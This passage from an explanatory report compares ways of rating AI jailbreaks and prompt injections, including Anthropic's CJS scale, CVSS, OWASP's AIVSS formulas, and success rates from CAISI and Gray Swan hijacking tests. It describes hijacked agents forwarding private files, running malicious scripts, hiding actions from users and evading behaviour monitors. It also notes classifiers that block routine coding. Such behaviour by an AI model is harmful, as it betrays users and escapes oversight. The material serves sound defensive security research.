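- CJS-3: High
- CJS-4: Critical

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Microsoft is among the companies helping to draft the framework. Two years earlier, it argued that jailbreaks should not have their own severity rating.

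A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points to get a provisional level.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on a single prompt, on the first or second try |
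| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. A technique also scores lower on capability gain if most of its output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to identify the correct parts. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the highest rating, CJS-4, to a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and the lowest, CJS-0, to a harmless SQL injection example from common tutorials.

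Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique was used to find a critical flaw in widely used software, if the jailbreak could be combined with others, or if the developer had no quick way to block it. The speed of a fix matters only at this last stage.

The total mixes severity with likelihood. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon someone might use it. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4. A secret, difficult method that gave experts a powerful and general advantage might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9, while a public trick of moderate use might score 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 12. It makes sense to fix the public trick first, but a government official who read the scores as a measure of possible damage would wrongly conclude that the public trick could do more harm.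 Reviewers could correct this by using their power to raise a level.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. The lower rating is reasonable for an old flaw that defenders have had years to repair. It is more awkward when the baseline moves because another company has released a capable model with weak safeguards, since that release would lower the rating of everyone else's jailbreaks without making anybody safer.

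Case A would probably get no CJS rating, because fraud without malware is outside the scope of Anthropic's cyber classifiers. The poem and the pathogen would probably get no rating either. If a general scale used the same rules, the poem would get CJS-0 because it provides no capability gain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want developers to extend it to other catastrophic risks, which would include the pathogen.

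0DIN's scheme, which covers more than hacking, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 according to how many models and vendors it affects, how easily it adapts to other subjects and how dangerous its output is. A method that worked only on the most capable model would lose points under this scheme, but it could score very high on Anthropic's scale because no weaker model could match what it unlocked. A common standard may yet emerge. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

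None of these factors covers the system around the model, which was the centre of Microsoft's argument in 2024. Resilient Cyber objects that the same jailbreak is much more serious in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. A model's developer can't know everywhere customers will use it, so the company that deploys the model has to make that part of the assessment itself, though Resilient Cyber doubts that most will.

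### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

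People disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On that evidence, the capability gain was close to zero. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wrote its severity scale after the episode. The scale requires a capability gain for any rating above CJS-0, and that was the point on which Anthropic's own case was strongest.

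Anthropic sorts jailbreaks of Fable 5 into three groups. Its classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and a *minor* jailbreak unlocks only those requests or ambiguous ones. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered every jailbreak reported by 30 June minor. Hall's count of 11 jailbreaks doesn't contradict this, because it doesn't measure the severity of what they unlocked.

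Widening the margin makes the jailbreaks people are likely to find less severe, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. It also blocks more legitimate use. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more routine coding and debugging. The Resilient Cyber article describes running into the safeguards while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

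When a classifier blocks a request, the software notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This makes false alarms less harmful, because someone with an innocent question may still get an answer. It also limits what an attacker can gain, since Opus 4.8 is less capable at hacking and any help it gives was already available.

Anthropic said in a June statement that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but that someone probably would eventually. It also promised to start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks.

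By November, Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A jailbreak of a stronger model can enable more harm, so a filter that keeps the risk acceptable for one model may not do so for its successor.

### Who assigns the grade

Developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models, often against criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have reason to grade leniently because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Some developers don't respond to jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper says he sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

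Confidentiality makes the grades hard to check. Anthropic and OpenAI pay bounties for CBRN jailbreaks but bar researchers from disclosing their findings without permission. Anthropic's restriction applies even after the jailbreak is fixed. Its newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but researchers can report the same method to other developers and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

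Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, would give the US government a larger role, with a central place to report jailbreaks and a process for assessing their severity and deciding how to respond. Either system would work more easily for hacking than for pathogens. An outsider who has the prompts from a cyber jailbreak can try them on weaker models, as Anthropic did, to see whether Fable 5 provided anything those models couldn't. For a pathogen, both the prompts and the answers may be too dangerous to circulate, so the public would have to trust a small group of vetted specialists.

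## Can a numeric score capture these threats?

Microsoft's severity table covers one company's products, and Anthropic's CJS scale covers one kind of jailbreak. Security teams mostly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10, to compare flaws across the software industry. In March 2026 OWASP released AIVSS, a draft extension of CVSS for AI agents. It raises a flaw's CVSS score according to how much power the agent has.

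### The eleven base metrics

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, maintains the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) and released version 4.0 in November 2023. A scorer answers eleven multiple-choice questions, called base metrics, and a calculator converts the answers into a score. Five of the metrics concern the attack and six concern the damage. The last column of the table shows how they apply to case C, in which a stranger's email makes the assistant forward a private file.

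| Base metric | What the scorer decides | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Anywhere on the internet |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must get round a built-in defence | Yes, if the assistant has an injection filter |
| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's full control | Arguably, if the model obeys only sometimes |
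| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None |
| User interaction | Whether anyone other than the attacker must take part | The user asks for a summary |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system (three metrics) | How much is lost in the product that has the flaw | Confidentiality, if the file belongs to the assistant's own system |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of subsequent systems (three metrics) | How much is lost anywhere else | Confidentiality, if the file belongs to another system |

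The scorer separates the vulnerable system from subsequent systems by considering what each part is for. In FIRST's example, a database that serves only a smart speaker counts as part of the speaker. By the same test, a document store that staff also open directly is a subsequent system for the email assistant. The scorer rates each loss as None, Low or High. Disclosure of a single file can count as High if it causes direct, serious harm.

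Some of these metrics don't fit LLMs well. FIRST doesn't count the number of attempts toward attack complexity, but an attack that may need several attempts can count under attack requirements. That metric has only two values, so a planted email that works nine times in ten could get the same value as one that works once in a hundred. User interaction can be None, Passive or Active. Passive includes ordinary use, such as visiting a web page that an attacker has altered, and asking for a summary of a hostile email seems similar.

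The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, lists final scores of 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High and 9.0 or higher as Critical. A score of 0.0 means no severity.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Scorers assume a reasonable worst case, including that the product is set up in whatever configuration the attack requires. An assistant with an optional mail-sending tool therefore gets the same base score for every customer, including those who turned the tool off. A customer can correct for this with optional environmental metrics, and can add a threat metric for whether attackers are already using the flaw. CVSS does not account for the number of customers affected or the money lost.

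### EchoLeak's two scores

The published scores for EchoLeak, the zero-click leak from Microsoft's Copilot, use the older CVSS version 3.1. GCVE's copy of the record shows 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from the National Vulnerability Database, which added its score a month later, according to the record's change history.

Microsoft and the NVD agreed that the attack works over a network, needs no privileges or user interaction, and causes a high loss of confidentiality. But Microsoft also found a small loss of integrity and a "changed" scope, meaning the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component, while the NVD found neither. Under the version 3.1 formula, changing only the scope value would raise the NVD's score to 8.6, and changing only the integrity value would raise it to 8.2, so the Critical rating depends on both.

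Microsoft's answer on scope is easier to defend because the leaked mail and documents belong to systems that people also use without Copilot. CVSS 4.0 replaces the scope question with two sets of damage metrics, but a scorer still has to decide whether the mailbox is part of Copilot or a separate system.

Microsoft also recorded that EchoLeak had no proven exploit and that an official fix existed. Those optional answers would lower its score to 8.1, which is High, but the databases still show 9.3 as the main score. GCVE's page also gives an EPSS figure, which estimates the probability of exploitation activity within 30 days. In November 2026, EchoLeak's figure was about 7%, higher than that of 94% of flaws, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers 18 months earlier.

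Such disagreements will become harder to see. NIST (2026) announced in April that the NVD would no longer routinely score flaws that their submitters had already scored, because CVE submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. A vendor's rating of its own product will therefore often be the only one. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of how consistently the NVD and submitters assign scores, treats a submitter's score as accepted by the NVD when it is the only one, because people usually use whatever score they find. According to the study, this may overstate agreement.

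Other Copilot flaws have a wide range of scores, so someone who knows only that Copilot has an "information disclosure" flaw can't guess its severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025) gives a score of 6.5 (Medium) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) gives 8.2 (High), although the two records have the same date, title, product and weakness code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59286* (2025), both for flaws from October 2025, give 9.3. Microsoft calls these flaws command injection, as it did with EchoLeak, but the records don't establish that the attacks used a prompt.

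A single score also doesn't show what kind of damage a flaw causes. Intruder, a security company, lists a Copilot flaw with a score of 7.5 that allows tampering but not data theft. The NVD gave the same score to EchoLeak, which allows theft without tampering. A law firm would probably fear the theft more, while a company that lets Copilot edit its accounts might fear the tampering more.

### Failures with nothing to score

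The fake bank message in case A breaks none of the three properties that CVSS covers. The scorer would set all six damage metrics to None, and the score would be 0.0.

Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, an article for the bug bounty platform Intigriti, draws the same boundary. CVSS works well when an injection makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order, because confidentiality is lost. But it has nothing to measure when a model produces hateful language on demand, even though the harm to a publisher of children's books could be considerable.

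A jailbreak that gives sustained help with a dangerous pathogen would get 0.0, the same score as one that produces a rude poem. CVSS 4.0 has a Safety value for injuries and deaths, but FIRST reserves it for attacks that also damage the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system, such as a hack of an insulin pump. A jailbroken chatbot keeps running and its data stays intact, so the Safety value doesn't apply even if the pathogen could kill many people.

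Case D, the invented deadline, can't be scored on the first CVSS metric, attack vector, because nobody attacked. The possible loss of a contract can't be scored either, because CVSS doesn't cover financial loss.

The planted false summary in case B can be scored, but the right score for integrity isn't obvious. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, and the summary is untrue. But the attacker altered no emails or other stored data. One scorer might choose Low, another None, and a third High if the false claim could lead to a ruinous purchase.

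### How AIVSS raises a score

AIVSS is for agents, so it doesn't address case A. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8, still the latest, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in a more powerful agent. For example, OWASP scores an SQL injection 8.0 in a passive reporting tool, but considers it catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor.

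The scorer starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score and works out how much of the distance to 10 the agent's powers should fill. This uplift is called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total score for ten features of the agent. Each feature scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial or limited, and 1 if fully present.

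| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | It has no outside access, or can only read | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services |
| Language | It takes only structured inputs | Natural-language prompts directly drive its plans and tools |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its environment drive its decisions |
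| Non-determinism | Identical inputs give identical results | Results vary widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Logs show fully why it acted | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It keeps long-term memory between sessions |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent interaction | It works alone | It belongs to a complex group of agents |
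| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can change its tools or control flow, or run code it generates |

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP says 0.97 is so close to 1 because many attacks on agents are plain text, which anyone can copy, and AI can turn a published description into a working attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The scorer assumes 1.00 unless there is evidence of stronger defences.

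In OWASP's tool-misuse example, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent on the internet, and the agent uses its code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The base score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0. With the default multiplier and no mitigation,

AARS = (10 − 9.4) × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52

AIVSS = 9.4 + 0.52 = 9.92, which rounds to 9.9

The goal-manipulation example changes much more. An attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers, without alerting the software that monitors its behaviour. The assistant has no relevant tools, and the base score is only 2.1. Its factor sum is 6.5, so

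AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw's rating rises from Low to High. When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by reducing its autonomy or memory, because patching the flaw would leave the main source of risk in place. David C also advises setting limits outside the model.

The 7.1 score applies to this mild scenario, not to goal manipulation in general. Earlier in the document, OWASP describes an email that makes an agent search an inbox for sensitive information, send it to the attacker and delete the original message. This attack is nearly the same as case C and would have a much higher base score, but OWASP does not calculate it.

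### Ten examples in two bands

OWASP works through ten examples, all with the 0.97 multiplier and no mitigation.

| Example | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4, Critical | 9.0 | 9.9, Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7, High | 8.0 | 9.7, Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1, High | 8.0 | 9.4, Critical |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4, Critical | 9.5 | 10.0, Critical |
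| Identity impersonation | 7.4, High | 7.5 | 9.3, Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8, Medium | 7.5 | 8.9, High |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9, Medium | 7.5 | 9.2, Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3, Critical | 6.5 | 9.7, Critical |
| Untraceability | 5.3, Medium | 6.5 | 8.3, High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1, Low | 6.5 | 7.1, High |

Of OWASP's ten examples, seven come out Critical and three High. Their starting CVSS scores put three in Critical, three in High, three in Medium and one in Low. The final scores are crowded near the top partly because OWASP chose serious risks and powerful agents for its examples, and partly because of the formula.

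If *k* is the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier, the score before mitigation is

CVSS × (1 − *k*) + 10 × *k*

This is a weighted average of the flaw's CVSS score and 10, where *k* is the weight on the 10. In the goal-manipulation example, *k* is about 0.63, so an extra CVSS point would add only 0.37 to the result. With a factor sum of 7.5, *k* is about 0.73, and even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would get 7.3. Seven of the ten examples have a factor sum of at least 7.5, so they would have been rated High or Critical whatever the flaw's CVSS score.

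The uplift is 5.0 for the inaccurate answers and 0.5 for the infected internal systems, the more severe flaw. OWASP describes an agent's powers as a "force multiplier", but a multiplier would add most to the worst flaws. The uplift instead fills part of the gap between the original score and 10, which keeps every score at or below 10 but squeezes scores together near the top.

Some of the uplift also comes from counting the same fact twice. In the tool-misuse example, OWASP rates the damage to subsequent systems as High because the agent is connected to internal development tools. It then scores the agent 1.0 for tools and 1.0 for multi-agent interaction, again because of those connections, although CVSS 4.0 had already accounted for much of the agent's reach.

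### What mitigation does to the score

OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including that floor. With strong mitigation, the tool-misuse example falls to 9.92 × 0.67 = 6.6, below its base of 9.4. No strongly mitigated flaw can score above 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is Medium. The mitigated goal-manipulation example scores 4.7, also Medium, and OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so inaccurate answers and a takeover of internal systems would have the same priority.

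A "partial" mitigation rating may cause more trouble in practice, because it caps the score at 8.3 and so rules out a Critical rating. OWASP's definition of "partial" includes defences that are incomplete, not reliably enforceable, or untested under realistic attack. Even an easily evaded phrase filter might qualify, so adding one could lower the worst possible flaw from Critical to High.

The same control can also lower the score by very different amounts depending on where the scorer enters it. If the flaw behind case C has a base score of 7.0 and the assistant's factors add up to 5.0, including 1.0 for autonomy because it sends mail without asking, the AIVSS score is 8.5. The developer then requires the user to approve every outgoing message. If the scorer reduces autonomy to 0, the score falls only to 8.2. If the scorer leaves autonomy alone and records the approval step as a strong mitigation,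 it falls to 5.7. The first reduction seems too small for a control that could stop the theft, and the second depends on a judgement of the control's strength, which the developer has a clear incentive to overrate.

### Mistakes in the worked examples

OWASP's own scorers had trouble applying some of the definitions. They gave the goal-manipulation agent 1.0 for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state". But under the rubric, 1.0 is only for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or generate or run code. Agents that can change only their own prompts or configuration get 0.5. A 0.5 here would lower the factor sum to 6.0 and the final score to 6.7, so the document's most striking example, a flaw that rises from Low to High, would rise only to Medium.

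The same example's base score contains another apparent error. OWASP rated user interaction as Active because the attacker has to converse with the assistant, but FIRST counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. The correct rating, None, would give a higher base score. Even if the correction raised the base score from 2.1 to 6.0, the final score would rise only from 7.1 to 8.5 and stay in the same band.

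The factors sometimes describe the agent that has the flaw and sometimes the attack, so two careful people could easily disagree about which to score. In the impersonation example, an attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, and the factors describe the attacker's own agent, including its autonomy and video tools. OWASP's usual advice to restrict the agent doesn't help the victim here. In the supply chain example, OWASP scores language as 0 because the attack uses code, regardless of what prompts the agent accepts from its users.

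### Can arithmetic produce an ordinal score?

OWASP calls AIVSS scores ordinal, meaning that they show which risk ranks higher but not by how much. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since the winner could be a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. OWASP therefore tells users not to average the scores.

Yet the formula subtracts, adds and multiplies numbers that have the same problem. An agent with five fully present factors and an agent with ten partial ones both have a factor sum of 5.0. If OWASP had made "partial" worth 0.4, the second agent would get 4.0 and rank lower. The rubric doesn't establish that a partial factor is exactly half as dangerous as a full one, or that long-term memory is as dangerous as broad tools, so the ranking depends partly on arbitrary choices.

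CVSS has faced a similar objection. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 critique by Spring and colleagues, who found no empirical or theoretical justification for the version 3 formula. AIVSS applies its own formula to the CVSS score.

OWASP's main reply is that users should act on the severity band and ignore small differences in the decimals. This helps, but a small difference can still change the band. The memory-manipulation example scores 8.9, which is High, and raising one factor by half a step would make it 9.1, which is Critical. The bands also do little to distinguish the flaws, because seven of the ten are in the top band.

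OWASP also describes the 0.67 factor for strong mitigation as provisional, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work. That is a fair response to the concern that the number is slightly wrong, but not to the objection to the structure, because any factor below about 0.9 would keep every flaw out of Critical. OWASP could instead apply the factor only to the uplift, which would preserve the floor. The mitigated tool-misuse example would then score 9.8, and a strong defence would hardly lower the score of any flaw with a high base score.

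An organisation could not currently enter the published scores for EchoLeak and the other Copilot flaws into AIVSS, because they are CVSS version 3 scores and OWASP accepts only version 4.0. INCIBE lists the version 4.0 severity of the other four flaws as pending, so somebody would have to score them again first.

### How consistently do people score?

A shared score is useful only if different people reach it from the same facts. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common vulnerabilities with version 3.1. The users disagreed most about attack vector, user interaction and scope. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of this group changed at least one severity rating.

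That may be less serious than it sounds, because the researchers planned for each person to score four flaws. If one rating in four changes at random, about 68% of people (1 − 0.75⁴) will change at least one. Even so, a one-in-four chance that the same expert would put a flaw in a different band is high for a system meant to set repair priorities.

Wunder and colleagues found that scoring errors had more to do with the metrics themselves than with the scorers' work experience or knowledge of the CVSS documentation, although 30% of the participants had never read it. About 85% of participants found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still considered it useful. Version 4.0 has since replaced the scope metric and given user interaction a third value, so the exact results may not apply to it.

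The early evidence for AIVSS looks much better. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, eight people from academia and industry answered the CVSS 4.0 and AIVSS questions for a set of threats. The researchers calculated severity bands from these answers. In 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%), the band matched the one calculated from an earlier scorer's answers.

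This is encouraging, but the formula makes agreement on bands easy. If two people agree that an agent's factor sum is 7.5, but one gives the flaw a CVSS score of 2.0 and the other 6.0, their AIVSS scores would be 7.8 and 8.9, both in the High band. A better test would also compare the raters' answers to each of the 21 questions and include weak agents and well-defended ones, because the formula spreads scores over more bands when the factor sum is low.

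### Decision trees and outcome levels

Some security teams use a decision tree instead of a score. They answer a few questions to reach an action, such as repairing a flaw at once or waiting for the next update. The best-known version is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which organisations with different responsibilities can use different trees. OWASP is developing a version for agents and intends teams to use it with AIVSS to turn a severity band into a decision suited to their organisation.

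CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has assessed EchoLeak using SSVC. According to GCVE, CISA recorded that there was no known exploitation, that attackers could automate the attack, and that the technical impact was "total". These answers are more informative than a 9.3 alone because they separate how bad the flaw is from whether anyone is using it. But they also need judgement. CISA first recorded the impact as "partial" in an earlier version of the record, and changed it within three days.

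Scores and decision trees also overlap. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, part of the SSVC documentation, expresses CVSS 4.0 as a set of decision tables. The tables sort a scorer's answers into six groups, each with a few levels, and combine the levels into a rating from None to Critical. A team that wants only the rating could use the tables without a numeric score.

For the email assistant, a developer could build a decision tree from Willison's three conditions for a leak: a stranger's text can reach the model, the assistant can read private files, and it can send something out without approval. If all three hold, the developer would have to change the design before release; otherwise, the tree would lead to a less urgent branch. The approval step that lowered the AIVSS score by 0.3 would change the decision here, because the third condition would no longer hold. The tree would not cover cases A and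 D unless the developer added questions about harmful content and reliance on false answers.

*FAST* (Anderson, 2026), a draft proposal for AI agents that hunt for vulnerabilities, sets severity levels by what an attacker demonstrably gains. Running commands on the target's systems is Critical, reading a limited set of sensitive data is High, and showing only that something exists is not worth reporting. Anderson proposed it because agents that rely on CVSS tend to exaggerate what they find. An agent unsure between two levels must choose the lower one, whereas AIVSS assumes weak defences until somebody proves otherwise. The evidence is one researcher's history of bug bounty reports, and the proposal excludes flaws in agents themselves. Its emphasis on demonstrated access would still suit case C, which would probably be High if the assistant could reach only a few files.

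For harmful content, Barlow recommends that each company define its own severity levels by the outcome, the people affected and the worst case for that business. Hateful text in a children's product could rank far above the same text on an internal page. Intigriti benefits from this recommendation because it sells help with writing such tables, but an outcome table can cover cases A and D, which CVSS cannot. Ratings would be hard to compare across companies, since one company's High may be another's Low. A buyer choosing between two assistants would learn little from the ratings unless both vendors published their tables.

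## What do attack tests say about likelihood?

A risk rating needs a likelihood as well as a severity. AIVSS reduces likelihood to a multiplier with three possible values, and OWASP's incident counts can't provide a likelihood. Most of the evidence on likelihood comes from tests in which people attack an agent and count how often they succeed.

A hijacking test pairs a user task with a planted instruction, as in AgentDojo. A program then checks the agent's tool calls for signs that the agent carried out the instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it did. Case C, the forwarded file, is easy to score this way. The false summary in case B is harder to score because it doesn't show up in the tool calls, so a person or another model has to read the reply.

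### CAISI's experiment of January 2025

CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that best resisted the attacks in AgentDojo. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in a simulated office. On the remaining tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target.

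The model is long out of date, so neither figure describes a current system. But both tests used the same model, and only the attackers' effort changed. Using the 11% as a likelihood would have badly underestimated the risk from a determined attacker.

### Five tasks behind one average

CAISI also compared five planted tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The others were to run a malicious script, to send out a login code, to send a phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day, and to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The attacks succeeded an average of 57% of the time with one try at each task, and 80% with 25 tries.

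If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance that all 25 would fail is

0.43²⁵ ≈ 0.0000000007

If each of the 25 tries had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one would succeed almost every time, so 80% is surprisingly low. One explanation is that the tasks differ greatly, with some succeeding nearly always and others hardly ever. For example, an attack that worked 71% of the time on four-fifths of tasks and never on the rest would average 57% on one try and 80% after 25. CAISI found large differences between tasks, which must explain at least part of the result. The tries may also not be independent.

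The rates and losses in the following table are invented, but the rates produce both of CAISI's averages and reflect its findings that the script task often succeeded and the large theft seldom did. Expected loss is the chance of at least one success multiplied by the loss.

| Planted task | Success on one try | At least one success in 25 | Loss if it succeeds | Expected loss, one try | Expected loss, 25 tries |
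|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless email | 100% | 100% | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Malicious script | 95% | 100% | $100,000 | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| Login code | 83% | 100% | $5,000 | $4,150 | $5,000 |
| Phishing emails | 6% | 79% | $20,000 | $1,200 | $15,700 |
| Theft and ransom | 1% | 22% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $222,000 |

The harmless email has the highest success rate and the theft the lowest, but the script has the highest expected loss from one try, followed by the theft. If an attacker has 25 tries, the theft becomes the greatest concern. CAISI reaches a similar conclusion without assigning a value to the damage. It considers the script disproportionately risky because it is likely to work and highly consequential, and it warns against dismissing the theft for its low success rate.

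The ranking depends on the loss estimates, which are usually rougher than the success rates. If the theft cost $400,000 instead of $1 million, the script would still rank first even after 25 tries.

### The public competition

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a much larger test, a public competition with CAISI, its British counterpart and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 frontier models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

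Participants controlled one fixed piece of the text that the agent read. They had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and not mention it in its final reply. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would miss the deadline much as in case D, but because of an attacker.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from the same family, were 1.0% and 1.3%. Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. These last two models get similar scores on a hard science test, so general ability does not explain the difference between them. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between capability and resistance to attack, which could have been chance, and think that how a developer trains its models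 matters more. NIST suggests that such comparisons can help people choose a model for an agent.

The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging only when they thought it had worked. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. The organisers also asked some vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. But people with more time, or more at stake than a share of $40,000 in prizes, might find better attacks, as CAISI's testers did when they worked on one model.

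An average success rate over all attempts also counts many failed experiments, which a real attacker could run in private. When the researchers reran attacks that had already beaten Claude or GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 therefore reflects how hard it was to find a working attack more than how often a working attack succeeds.

### Six rates for one model

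Other test methods gave very different numbers for Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate Gray Swan benchmark that used only "very strong" attacks and allowed repeated tries.

| What the rate measures | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Successes among all attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Successes among reruns of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
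| Success of one very strong attack | 4.7% |
| At least one success in 10 very strong attacks | 33.6% |
| Competition scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35.1% |
| At least one success in 100 very strong attacks | 63% |

All six figures can be correct, and a vendor could quote any of them. If tries were independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would grow to about 38% over 10 tries and 99% over 100. The measured rate was close to this at 10 tries (33.6%) but far lower at 100 (63%). The attacks probably succeed early in scenarios where the model is weak, while in others even a hundred tries achieve little. Extrapolating from a single-try rate is therefore reasonable for a few attempts but overstates the danger from many.

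The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models, with success rates of 44–81%. Attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A model can therefore become more likely to be hijacked when someone finds an attack that beats a competitor's better-defended model.

### Models in 2026

Gray Swan held the competition five more times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Developers now use attacks from the competition to benchmark new models.

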